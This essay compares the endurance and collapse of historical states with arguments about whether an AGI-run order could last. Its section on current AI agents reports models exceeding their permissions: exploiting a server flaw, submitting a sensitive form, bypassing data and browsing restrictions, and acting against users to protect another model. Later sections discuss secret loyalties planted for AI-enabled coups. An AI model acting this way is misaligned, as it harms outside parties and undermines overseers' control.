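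The main example has eleven factions, so each produces about 9.1% of the total. The penalty for rebelling is 2% of the total, which leaves a rebel with 7.1%. A faction therefore cooperates until its share falls below 7.1%. When the weakest faction leaves, everyone else's share shrinks by about 2%, which may push the next weakest below 7.1%. Sometimes only one faction leaves, but if many are close to the threshold, they leave one after another and the state collapses. Power then evens out and the factions start to cooperate again.

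In this model, the leading faction is strongest just before the collapse, so a state that looks very powerful may be close to failure. Lawson and Oak cite the Egyptian king Akhenaten and the Roman emperors Domitian and Commodus as rulers whose displays of power came before unrest. The Qin and Sui dynasties also fit, since both fell soon after huge building projects. But none of the five final endings fits this pattern. For example, the last western Roman emperor had almost no power, and the last Chinese emperor was a small child.

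Lawson and Oak did not fit the model to data, and they acknowledge that it makes collapse inevitable. They chose historical examples that matched it and did not count powerful rulers whose states stayed calm. The model also does not let a government crush rebels before a revolt spreads or limit its own power to keep others loyal. Venice did both, using the Council of Ten against rebels and limiting the doge's power to keep others loyal.

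Lawson and Oak did study a version in which two factions think ahead. Both do fairly well if they take turns in the stronger position, but each is tempted to insist on leading every time. Lawson and Oak call this a form of the prisoner's dilemma, but their ranking of the outcomes makes it closer to the game of chicken, because a faction with an aggressive rival does better by giving way than by fighting. Most Tokugawa lords seem to have given way until Choshu's victory in 1866 made resistance more likely to succeed.

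### Outside shocks

Another view is that many states are weak for long periods and outside events decide when they fall. This view explains the dates of the endings better than the other theories do. Nothing in Japan set 1853 apart from earlier years until Perry arrived. The same French army ended the republics of Venice and Genoa a month apart.

But the same orders had survived other serious shocks. After a defeat in 1509, Venice lost most of its mainland territory to a coalition that included France and the Holy Roman Empire, but it recovered most of it within about eight years. No Chinese dynasty fell soon after the largest volcanic eruptions. Lawson and Oak point out that Persia thrived in periods when farming declined in the neighbouring Roman Empire. To explain an ending, we therefore need to know how well the government could respond to a shock, as well as the shock itself. The French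 army of 1797 may be an exception, because even a well-run Venice would probably have lost.

*Candidacy and Trigger* (Sestak 2026) tested a similar idea on modern countries. It compared 29 crises between 1979 and 2021 with 60 stable periods, five from each of twelve stable countries. The stable periods were chosen to avoid the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. A statistical model used data on markets, debt, health, inequality and the quality of government to tell the crises from the stable periods. Given a randomly chosen crisis and a randomly chosen stable period, the model gives the crisis the higher risk score about 91% of the time.

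Many of the warning signs were visible ten years before a crisis. Poor government was the strongest, and debt got worse in the last few years. Inequality was already higher in the countries that later had a crisis, but it did not rise faster there during the preceding decade. Sestak also found no sign of the growing instability that systems often show as they near a tipping point. None of five equations could predict how inequality would change from year to year. Sestak concludes that lasting weaknesses show which countries are at risk, and that events outside the model determine when a crisis comes.

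That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The model did not find a gradual build-up in yearly inequality data, but that does not prove the trigger came from abroad. A coup can have entirely domestic causes, and the model was worse at recognising coups than most other crises. It did worst on currency crises, scoring 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The comparison is also fairly easy because all the stable periods come from countries chosen for their stability. The model may have learned to distinguish stable countries from others, which is simpler than distinguishing a dangerous decade from a safe one in the same country. Its list of crises includes South Korea's 1997 currency crisis and Thailand's 2014 coup, neither of which was a collapse in the sense historians mean when they write about western Rome.

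Sestak published a ranking of 202 countries so that others can check whether more crises occur among the top twenty than the bottom twenty between 2026 and 2036. This is a better test than explaining past cases, but a country's rank can change greatly with the data used. The Netherlands ranks 194th on government and debt data, but tenth in a smaller list of 34 countries that adds market data.

### The limits of five survivors

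We chose these five orders because they lasted, so a feature they share may have nothing to do with their survival. Suppose that 80% of all pre-modern states taught that the ruler had a sacred right to rule, and that the teaching made no difference to how long they lasted. There would still be about a one-in-three chance that all five taught it. To learn whether it helped, we would need to know how common it was among states that failed early.

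A few short-lived predecessors allow closer comparisons. The Qin governed much as the Han did but made heavier demands on their subjects. Toyotomi Hideyoshi left a five-year-old heir, while Tokugawa Ieyasu handed over to an adult son. These pairs suggest that restraint and a planned succession helped, and they are more informative than the table because each compares two governments of nearly the same country. But each pair differed in other ways. For example, the Han and the Tokugawa could learn from the governments they replaced.

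The five cases are not fully independent either. Rome ended the Egyptian monarchy, and Venice helped to sack Constantinople in 1204. China and Japan faced the same Western powers within a few years of each other, so their crises are closer to one test of outside pressure than two. Governments also copied one another, as the Tang did with the Sui law code. Primogeniture spread similarly, and Kokkonen and Sundell had to check that their result did not simply reflect a general trend towards stability over the same period.

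Most of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome. *The people's history of collapse* points out that researchers usually rely on records left by rulers, nobles and other literate people, who had the most to lose when a government fell and so would tend to describe its end as a disaster. New rulers, like the Chinese dynasties that wrote their predecessors' histories, had reason to justify the fall, so their accounts make it look as if every fallen state had already decayed.

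Sources not written for posterity can correct some of this. The excavated Qin statutes and the records of Japanese villagers' guns, for example, contradicted well-known stories. Historians have far fewer such records for Egypt than for Venice or Japan, so the claim that a government had already decayed is hardest to check for Egypt, the oldest case.

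## Would the same causes of failure threaten an order run by AGI?

An order run by AGI could escape some common causes of failure, including the death of rulers and the disloyalty of officials, but only if its builders could make AI systems that stay loyal. Nobody can do that reliably yet. Conquest is harder to rule out. Foreign powers had a part in all five historical endings, and only a power without serious rivals would be safe from conquest.

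### The argument that AGI could make an order last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the fullest case that an order run by AGI could last. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they argue that AGI would make it possible to store a detailed set of goals without loss, and to staff an institution with AI systems that pursue those goals competently and faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goals could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons or honouring a religion.

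They also list four reasons why governments have fallen and explain how AGI could remove each one.

| Cause | Examples | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years; Spain and its local allies conquered the Aztecs | A world government, or one power without equals |
| Ageing and death of leaders | Soviet and Chinese policy changed after Stalin and Mao died | AGI systems that do not age, with copies in many places |
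| New technology that favours new values | Farming made people more accepting of hierarchy; printing helped Protestantism to spread | Dominance over rivals and, eventually, no major technologies left to invent |
| Revolt at home | Armies launch coups or refuse to stop them | Officials and soldiers that are loyal by design, and overwhelming force |

The causes overlap, and Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. They want to show that past instability is weak evidence against future stability.

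The goals would survive because computers can copy them exactly. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a file, each with a 1% chance of damage between checks, and restores all of them to the majority version at every check. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged between checks is about 1 in 3,400. With nine copies, it is about 1 in 82 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

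Even a text that survives does not contain answers to questions its writers never considered, and people can lose the ability to read it, as they did with Egypt's temple inscriptions. An AGI-run institution could instead store a mind, either a simulation of a human brain or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. Later systems could then ask it what the founders would have wanted.

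The philosopher William MacAskill describes how an AGI might preserve a political order in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. In his scenario, a dominant government trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it, then gives it control over the police and the army. The government also stores copies of the original AGI and later runs them to check that the working systems still have the same goals after learning and changing. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could question the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

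Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about preserving an order's goals and keeping a dominant institution in power. They are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal, because they cannot identify every way the systems' goals might change. They think an order could quite easily last for millions of years on Earth, since it could forbid economic and technological change. Lasting for trillions of years would require leaving Earth and might mean meeting aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that such an order is possible.

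These are judgements about what people could build. In its guide *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates a less than 1% chance that a lasting worldwide totalitarian regime will arise, based on a calculation it describes as highly simplified. Other kinds of lock-in might be more likely, and some might be welcome, such as a permanent guarantee of basic rights.

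### Rulers who do not age

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession did more than anything else to change communist Russia and China. He noted on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Mao's successor let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, Caplan sees an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Since Stalin died in 1953, this implies a yearly risk of losing power of only about 0.3%.

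Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagrees. His analysis of dictators found that without ageing they would rule only about four years longer on average. A comment in the online discussion *Forever Leaders* explains that something other than death usually ends a dictator's rule.

Suppose, for example, that a dictator has a 5% chance of being overthrown each year and a 1.25% chance of dying in office. The average rule then lasts 16 years, but it would last 20 if dictators never died in office.

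The average gain is a poor guide to how long the most secure dictators would last, though. If one dictator in a hundred gained four hundred years and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would still be four years. The same comment adds that dictators differ from democratic leaders mainly in how much the length of their rule varies. A single very secure ruler of a world government might be enough for lock-in, and data on rulers with ordinary lifespans cannot show how long such a person would last.

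Sandberg asks how long a ruler stays in power, while Caplan mainly argues that policy changes when one dies. China's emperors fit both views. Their reigns ended at the same rate whatever their age when they took the throne, which suggests that old age was not the main threat to their rule. But the empire outlived hundreds of them, so their deaths rarely threatened the order. A death did the most damage when the heir was weak, as Hideyoshi's heir was.

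Dictators are already getting older. Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, found that their average age rose from 55 to 65 after 1950, while democratic leaders' average age stayed at about 55. This could be because dictators are living longer or because they have better methods of holding on to power.

An AGI system would not die, but its owners would probably want to replace it with a better one, and each replacement would be a kind of succession. Finnveden and colleagues expect the old system to test the new one thoroughly first. Tokugawa Ieyasu took a similar precaution when he made his son shogun but kept most of the power. An institution could instead refuse to upgrade, but then it would have to stop everyone else from building something more capable.

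### Officials and soldiers who do not rebel

History strongly supports the claim that rulers have most to fear from the people they rely on. Peasant uprisings caused very few of the unnatural deaths of Chinese rulers, while rebellious soldiers or lords brought down the governments of western Rome, the Qing and the Tokugawa. Caplan likewise argues in his lecture notes that nearly all dictators risk a coup if they ignore other powerful people.

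If every soldier and official shared the institution's goal, this danger would largely disappear. Yuan Shikai could not have bargained away the Qing throne if his troops had answered only to the dynasty. A government would also know more about what its officials were doing, because it could inspect their records and test them in simulated situations. The Qing court could hardly supervise its distant officials.

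A regime staffed by loyal AGIs might still be divided if they were copies of a person. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had trained an AGI to imitate him closely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Finnveden and colleagues point out that each copy of a human mind would care about its own happiness, so the copies could come into conflict. Chinese emperors had a comparable problem with their relatives, as in the civil war among the Western Jin princes. AI systems designed from scratch might avoid this if their goals gave no special weight to their own interests.

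### How well AI agents follow instructions now

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). It said Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, and got around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

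In a test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

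These incidents look more like the work of overzealous officials than of conspirators. In a September assessment of similar cases, Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, did not hide their actions and did not work with other agents. However, Anthropic's alignment blog describes staged scenarios in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

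Agents that behave well alone may do worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

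With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five points or less for two weaker ones. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17.

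In teams, agents mostly kept to their own part of the program. They tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it explained 84% of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but less of the gap on the news task. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with permission to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

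The study covers only Claude models, and it measured how agents balanced two conflicting goals, not whether they obeyed. Still, it suggests that an institution may be disloyal even when its members are loyal. Chinese magistrates failed the emperor partly because they wanted money for themselves, a motive these agents lacked. The remedy is also risky, because an agent with authority over everything can do the most harm if it fails. The western Roman emperors had that problem with their supreme generals.

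Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, but argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, and the institution could use slow, expensive checks because no competitor could overtake it. If the problem proves too hard, they expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up ruling, rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

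The reply is reasonable for an institution that is already dominant. But a government would probably need capable and trustworthy AI to become dominant, and it would risk losing the race for dominance if it used slow methods. The problem may therefore become easier only after a government has survived that race.

### Learning and unforeseen cases

An AI system that starts out loyal might not stay loyal. Error correction ensures that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but a program that learns can change its behaviour while running as designed. An AGI governing a country would have to keep learning about the world. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and knowledge, and if the same is true of AGI, new knowledge could shift its goals.

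A goal can also change when the meaning of its words changes. An order devoted to protecting Roman citizens would have protected a minority of the empire's people in 211 CE and almost every free person a year later, after Caracalla extended citizenship. An AI system could keep applying the same rule and still do something the order's founders did not intend.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could return its AI systems to an earlier, tested state at regular intervals, and have systems with less exposure to new ideas supervise the others. For an important decision, it could start many copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders and let them vote. If their answers depended on the order, that would be a warning sign. Voting reduces random errors, but it does not help when every copy makes the same mistake.

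An institution that was still worried could ban the ideas that caused trouble, or stop all research and social change. This might work, whatever its effect on the people living under it, but only if nobody outside could take advantage of the stagnation. Tokugawa Japan was stable with outdated weapons until American warships arrived in 1853.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could remove almost all the internal drift it wanted to remove. The estimate is hard to check because no AI system has had to keep its goals for even a decade.

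Rules also run into situations that nobody foresaw, such as Perry's arrival in Japan. Suppose the shogunate could have consulted a stored copy of Ieyasu. He would have needed to learn about steamships, the defeat of China and 250 years of Japanese history, which might have changed his views. Whoever chose what to tell him would also have gained influence.

Finnveden and colleagues say that if the stored minds could not agree, the institution could choose an option that was imperfect but clearly not disastrous. That is sensible when such an option exists, but in 1853 both obvious choices were dangerous, since refusing risked a war and accepting angered many lords.

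### New technology and natural disasters

New technology helped to end several of the five orders. Sometimes it changed people's values, most clearly in China, where books and newspapers helped to spread the idea of a republic. Usually, though, it made an order's enemies stronger, as cannon did at Constantinople and steam warships did in Japan, so most of the danger from new technology is part of the danger from rivals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that once one power is far ahead of everyone else, no invention is likely to help a weak group enough to overtake it.

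To reach that point, a government would have to survive a period of very fast change. MacAskill suggests that it could do this in steps, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If it was fairly sure of lasting ten years, it could use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Seventeen such steps would take it past a million years. With a 5% risk of failure at each step, it would have about a 42% chance of getting that far. If the risk began at 10% and halved with each step, the chance would be about 81%.

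If each step is twice as long as the last, a government's risk of ending can stay at 5% per step only if its yearly risk halves each time. The risk has not followed this pattern in past states. Researchers disagree about whether a state's risk of ending stays constant or rises over its first two centuries. To keep its risk at 5% per step, an AGI-run government would have to be safer than past states and keep getting safer.

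Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of a natural disaster destroying civilization for good is about 1 in 10,000 this century. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years would be about 37%. An order run by AI could lower the risk, because computers do not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an eruption or asteroid blocked the sun. Failed harvests would also matter less if the government's soldiers were machines that did not need food.

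### Rivals

The argument depends most heavily on Finnveden and colleagues' assumption that the institution would have uncontested military and economic power, which none of the five orders had for long. They note that outsiders can also weaken a government without attacking it. Caplan, for example, argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in the West were obviously richer and happier.

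A dominant institution could use AI to watch everyone else. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain. At that price, one AI watcher for each of eight billion people, day and night, would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times what the world produces. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between $2 trillion and $117 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming as powerful as the institution or leaving for space.

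It is much less clear that any institution will become dominant. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, and in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) he named lock-in as a weak point in that argument. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of instability, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited knowledge of their own countries. But he sees no strong reason to expect it to end competition between societies, since governments run by digital minds could still attack one another.

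Karnofsky was responding partly to a criticism on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, that competition would continue and favour whoever worked hardest, until nearly everyone had to work almost all the time to survive. Such a future would be predictable in some ways, though no government would have chosen it. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, raises a related objection, that AI institutions with conflicting values might fight until natural selection determined the outcome.

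Karnofsky describes several ways competition might end. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of a several-century lead in a few months. The major powers might divide up space and agree to leave one another alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. He is "far from confident" about any of this.

MacAskill thinks an advantage for defenders could make a world of several powers stable. Countries could also use AGI to enforce treaties, he thinks, if they could verify what each other's systems were built to do. But he acknowledges that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, did not last. A permanent advantage would have to survive every later invention, which is why he ties it to a time when nothing important is left to invent.

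### What rivals did for states

MacAskill points out that a world government would not face competition from other states, one of the main pressures to change, and treats this as a reason it might last. But that competition may also have kept governments competent. Japan's gunsmiths had little reason to improve their weapons during two centuries of peace, and Venice let its forces decline after its last Ottoman war.

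In Japan and Venice this neglect became fatal only when a foreign power arrived, and a world government would have no foreign power to fear. The Qing are a more worrying example because they had no equal among their neighbours in the eighteenth century, yet their government weakened and large revolts began decades before the first war with Britain.

Rivals also did much damage, for example by driving Rome and the Ming to raise taxes. Competition may have made the surviving states stronger while shortening the life of the typical state. Nobody seems to have tested this across many states, and the five cases cannot settle it.

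An AGI-run institution could try to make up for a lack of rivals by simulating crises and testing how its systems responded. This would probably catch many ordinary failures, such as corrupt officials or slow reactions to a famine. It would be less useful against threats the test designers had not imagined.

Outsiders also rebuilt states that had failed, as the Theban kings did in Egypt and the Northern Wei did in northern China. A world government would have no outsiders to rebuild it if it failed.

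Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could keep spare AI systems, records and equipment around the world, so that it could recover from anything short of a global disaster. After a war or an earthquake, recovery would probably be much faster than the century and a half that Egypt needed. But if the institution failed because of a fault in its own design, restoring it from copies would restore the fault too. The Han lasted partly because they kept much of the Qin system but eased the demands that had led to revolt.

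## Who benefited from stable rule, and what protected the rest?

Stable rule benefited the elite most. Ordinary people gained from peace and trade, but they paid taxes and did forced labour, and in crowded Roman towns they were often ill. They had some protection because rulers needed their taxes, work and military service. If AI could supply all three, rulers would have less reason to treat people well, so an order run by AGI could last a very long time and still be bad to live under.

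### Were people healthier after Rome fell?

Kemp, who blames inequality for most collapses, also argues that many people gained from them. In his newspaper interview, he said people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. He thinks collapse often freed farmers in early states from domination and taxes.

Height is a useful clue to health because children who are often ill or hungry tend to become shorter adults. In *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (2019), Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk collected bone measurements for more than 10,000 adults born between 500 BCE and 750 CE. They combined the lengths of four long bones into one score because the usual formulas for estimating height fit Roman bodies badly. The score was lowest in the late first century CE, near the peak of Roman power, then rose slowly until the fifth century, when it began to rise much faster.

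This supports Kemp's claim about height but not his explanation. Family incomes in Roman Egypt rose from about twice subsistence at the start of the first century to about four times subsistence just before an epidemic in 165. Animal bones, food remains and the ruins of houses suggest that people across the empire ate and lived best when their bones were shortest. Bones also began to lengthen again about three centuries before the western government fell.

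Jongman and colleagues think disease is the most plausible explanation. Towns were crowded, many houses had the toilet in the kitchen, and ships and roads carried infections between towns. When the population fell and the towns shrank, people became poorer but probably caught fewer diseases. Town life also seems to have harmed health in Roman Britain. The Past's *Assessing the impact of Roman occupation on health* reports signs of poor health in 26% of infants from before the conquest, 41% of infants in the Roman countryside and 61.5% of those in Roman towns.

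Studies of single regions give a less clear picture. Quade and Gowland, in *Height and Health in Roman and Post-Roman Gaul, a Life Course Approach*, examined 844 skeletons and found that thigh bones were longer after Roman rule. People under Roman rule had more tooth enamel defects, a sign of childhood illness or hunger, but later people had more of the eye-socket damage linked to anaemia. Both Roman cemeteries were in towns, while eight of the eleven later ones were in the countryside, so the comparison is partly between town and country.

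In Milan, height hardly changed. Biehler-Gomez, del Bo and colleagues (2023), in *The diachronic trend of female and male stature in Milan*, measured 549 skeletons, mostly of poor people, from the past two thousand years. Men averaged 168.7 cm in the Roman period and 168.0 cm in the early Middle Ages, while women averaged 157.1 cm and 158.2 cm. With only 50 to 65 people of each sex per period, the study could easily have missed a change of a centimetre or two. Still, it shows that a large rise in height did not happen everywhere.

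Skeletons can give a misleading picture of how well people lived. Many Romans cremated their dead until the first century CE, and richer families may have done so more often, which would leave mostly poor people in graves from that period. Average adult height can also fall when care improves, because more sick children survive and may grow up short.

Survivors of a plague may grow taller because so many others died. If a third of a village dies and the harvest stays almost the same, each survivor has nearly 50% more food. The average person is better off only because the average excludes those who died.

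### Did collapse make societies fairer?

In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, Scheidel (2017) argues that every large fall in inequality followed a mass war, a violent revolution, a plague or the collapse of a state. Collapse reduced inequality because the wealth of the rich depended on the state's protection and their political connections. Scheidel's earliest examples include the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom. The Roman elite had estates all around the Mediterranean and lost much of their wealth when the empire broke up.

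The gap between rich and poor can shrink even as the poor get poorer. Suppose a landowner has an income of 100 and a farmer has 2. If collapse leaves the landowner with 10 and the farmer with 1.5, the ratio of their incomes falls from 50:1 to about 7:1, but both are poorer.

Plague raised the incomes of poor people who survived it, but only for a time. Scheidel estimates in *The only conquerors of inequality are the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse* (2017) that real wages in places like England rose by about 150% after the Black Death, which killed half the people there. Once the population recovered, wages fell and rents rose again.

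Researchers also disagree about how unequal Rome was. Milanovic (2019), in *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region*, calls inequality within the empire low and thinks it was probably lower around 700 than under Augustus. Discover Magazine's *Income inequality may have caused the collapse of the Roman Empire* reports research that found high inequality in Rome and even higher inequality in Han China.

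Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as high inequality. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has everything. In a poor society it cannot get near 1, because the rich can't take so much that everyone else starves. If the average income is α times what a person needs to survive, the highest possible Gini is about 1 − 1/α, reached when a tiny elite takes everything above that minimum. This limit is 0.5 when α is 2 and only 0.2 when α is 1.25. A Gini of 0.2 would look very equal today, even though the elite in that society was taking all it could.

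Officials' pay is another imperfect measure. In *Long-term wage inequality in imperial China*, Wu, Tong and Zhou (2025) converted officials' salaries into rice and compared them with peasants' earnings. The gap grew until the Tang dynasty and shrank afterwards, with a smaller rise and fall within each dynasty. But salaries leave out the extra money that officials took from taxpayers. Sng argues that this was a serious problem under the Qing, so the real gap may not have shrunk as much as the gap in salaries.

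### Peace in Japan and war in China

Tokugawa Japan shows that a stable order could bring large gains that people shared unevenly. Economic historians estimate that output per person rose by about a third between the 1720s and the 1840s, while the population stayed at around 30 million. But skeletons from the period are among the shortest in Japanese history. Some of the rise in output per person came from families limiting how many children they raised, and in parts of eastern Japan parents commonly killed newborns they did not want to raise.

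National averages also hide the famines. In the 1780s the northern domain of Hirosaki lost roughly a third of its people. Shortly before the harvest failed, its government had shipped rice to Edo and Osaka to pay its debts. The peace did not protect these farmers from the effects of their lord's finances.

In China, the end of a dynasty could be far worse for ordinary people than a long peace. Ko and colleagues' list of the deadliest wars shows this, but death tolls are very hard to establish. Tang officials registered about 53 million people in 755, the year An Lushan rebelled, and about 17 million in 764, and some popular accounts count the whole difference of 36 million as deaths.

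Much of that fall came from the collapse of record-keeping. Rebel generals who became governors did not report the households in their provinces to the capital, and many families fled or hid from the tax collector. The same problem affects the figures from the previous change of dynasty, when the Sui registered nearly nine million households in 609 and the early Tang could find fewer than three million. Many people certainly died in both periods, but the registers mainly show how many taxpayers the government could reach.

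Kemp's claim holds better for some collapses than others. A farmer in fifth-century Gaul might have paid less tax and caught fewer diseases after the Roman government fell, while a farmer in northern China in the 750s faced armies and hunger. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be disastrous, because it would be global and most people could not go back to farming.

### Why rulers gave way to their subjects

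The missing taxpayers of the 760s also show why rulers had to be careful. A government needed farmers to pay taxes, young men to fight and officials to run the provinces, and any of them could refuse. Farmers could hide grain, move to a landlord who kept officials away, or revolt. Japanese lords avoided shooting at protesters partly because they needed villagers to keep accepting their rule.

A ruler's need for labour protected people only when they could refuse to provide it, since otherwise he could force them to work. Late Roman emperors tied many workers to their occupations, and the Qin and Sui dynasties demanded so much work that revolts followed. After the Black Death, landlords in western Europe mostly failed to hold wages down, but in much of eastern Europe they bound peasants more tightly to the land over the following centuries.

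Britain is a clear example of a government making a concession to people it needed. Before the First World War, about 40% of British men could not vote. Millions of men then served in the army, and many who could already vote would have lost that right because living abroad broke the residence rule. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21, to men of 19 who had served in the war, and to most women over 30.

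Scheidel argues that mass war strongly promoted wider voting rights, trade unions and the welfare state. But Britain had been widening the vote since 1832, so the First World War may only have sped up a change that was already likely. The neutral Netherlands gave all men the vote in 1917, but it had called up a large army, so its example doesn't show that voting rights would have spread as quickly without mobilisation.

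### If rulers no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by making states less dependent on their people, even if no AI system rebelled. Companies would replace workers with cheaper AI, and governments would come to rely on taxes on AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Armies and police would need fewer people. Each step might look sensible, and a country that refused could fall behind its rivals.

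The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that earned more from AI could spend more on lobbying for rules that favoured AI, and AI-written news and entertainment could make people more willing to accept those rules. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people might grow richer while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they could no longer secure even basic needs. They think the loss of influence could become permanent.

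A weak point of these gradual scenarios is the assumption that people would not stop the process while they still could. The 2026 critique *Why do we need social singularity* points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Workers who lost their jobs early would still have votes and could still strike or riot. Governments might also slow AI down, as Chinese officials slowed railways by buying the country's first working line and tearing it up in 1877. But resisting new technology also left China weaker against foreign powers, and this kind of pressure worries Kulveit and colleagues.

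Rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people, are the nearest modern comparison. Many of them are autocracies, which fits the theory. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time and found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Oil states are also an imperfect test because they still need human soldiers and officials.

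Japan's samurai are a closer example of what can happen to a group when a government stops needing its service. Once the new government had conscripts with modern rifles, it replaced the samurai's salaries with bonds that paid most of them less. Conscripts then helped defeat the samurai who rebelled in Satsuma. Most samurai could find other work, such as being officials, teachers or policemen. People might not have that option if AGI could do every job as well and as cheaply as they could.

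### How a few people could take control

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, uses the samurai as a mild example of a danger that could be much worse with AI. He worries less about AI escaping human control than about who would control the people who control it. Competing governments might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies might then take over large parts of the economy. Whether this happens depends on how easily rivals could catch up with the leading companies.

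Carvalho also argues that an elite that no longer needed workers or soldiers would have no reason to pay for schools, healthcare or a guaranteed income. In his view, industrial countries built welfare states largely to prevent socialist revolutions, and an elite with no fear of revolt might abandon them. He adds that people might stop learning skills when they saw AI doing everything better, which would make them easier to replace.

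Carvalho describes this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and it would happen only if several things went wrong together. The scenario also assumes that the elite would act only from self-interest, but many people support schools and healthcare for reasons unrelated to needing workers. The historical cases can't show how strong those reasons would be on their own, because the rulers in all five needed their subjects.

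Power could also change hands suddenly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed many helpers, who could refuse. Yuan Shikai's attempt to become emperor failed partly because his own generals would not support him, but AI soldiers and officials might not refuse to help with a similar attempt.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that armies and governments later used, and inspectors might not find it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

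Some researchers recommend that military AI follow the law instead of any one person's orders, that independent experts check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most powerful systems. These precautions address a problem with the argument that loyal AI would make a government stable. Officials who never disobeyed would protect a ruler from a coup, but they would also let him carry one out against the legislature and the courts.

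### What could protect people instead

AI might make people so rich that generosity would cost very little. If output per person grew a hundredfold, a government could give everyone today's average income with 1% of total output. Even a fairly selfish elite might agree to that, but the payments might not continue if nobody could enforce them. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and jobs. He could afford to be generous, but the timing suggests that he was also afraid of revolt.

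AI could also enforce protections as firmly as privileges. The AGI-enforced constitution MacAskill describes in his Forethought essay could guarantee everyone food, a vote and the freedom to leave, and AI police might follow such rules more faithfully than human police have. But a permanent constitution would also preserve its drafters' mistakes, just as one written in Rome under Augustus would have protected slave owners.

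It might then be hard to tell whether people living under such a constitution were well off. MacAskill points out that rulers might one day choose the preferences of new AI systems, and even of children. A dictator would not need to watch subjects who were certain never to rebel. Those subjects might sincerely say they were content, so their answers would be an even less reliable measure of welfare than Roman bones are.

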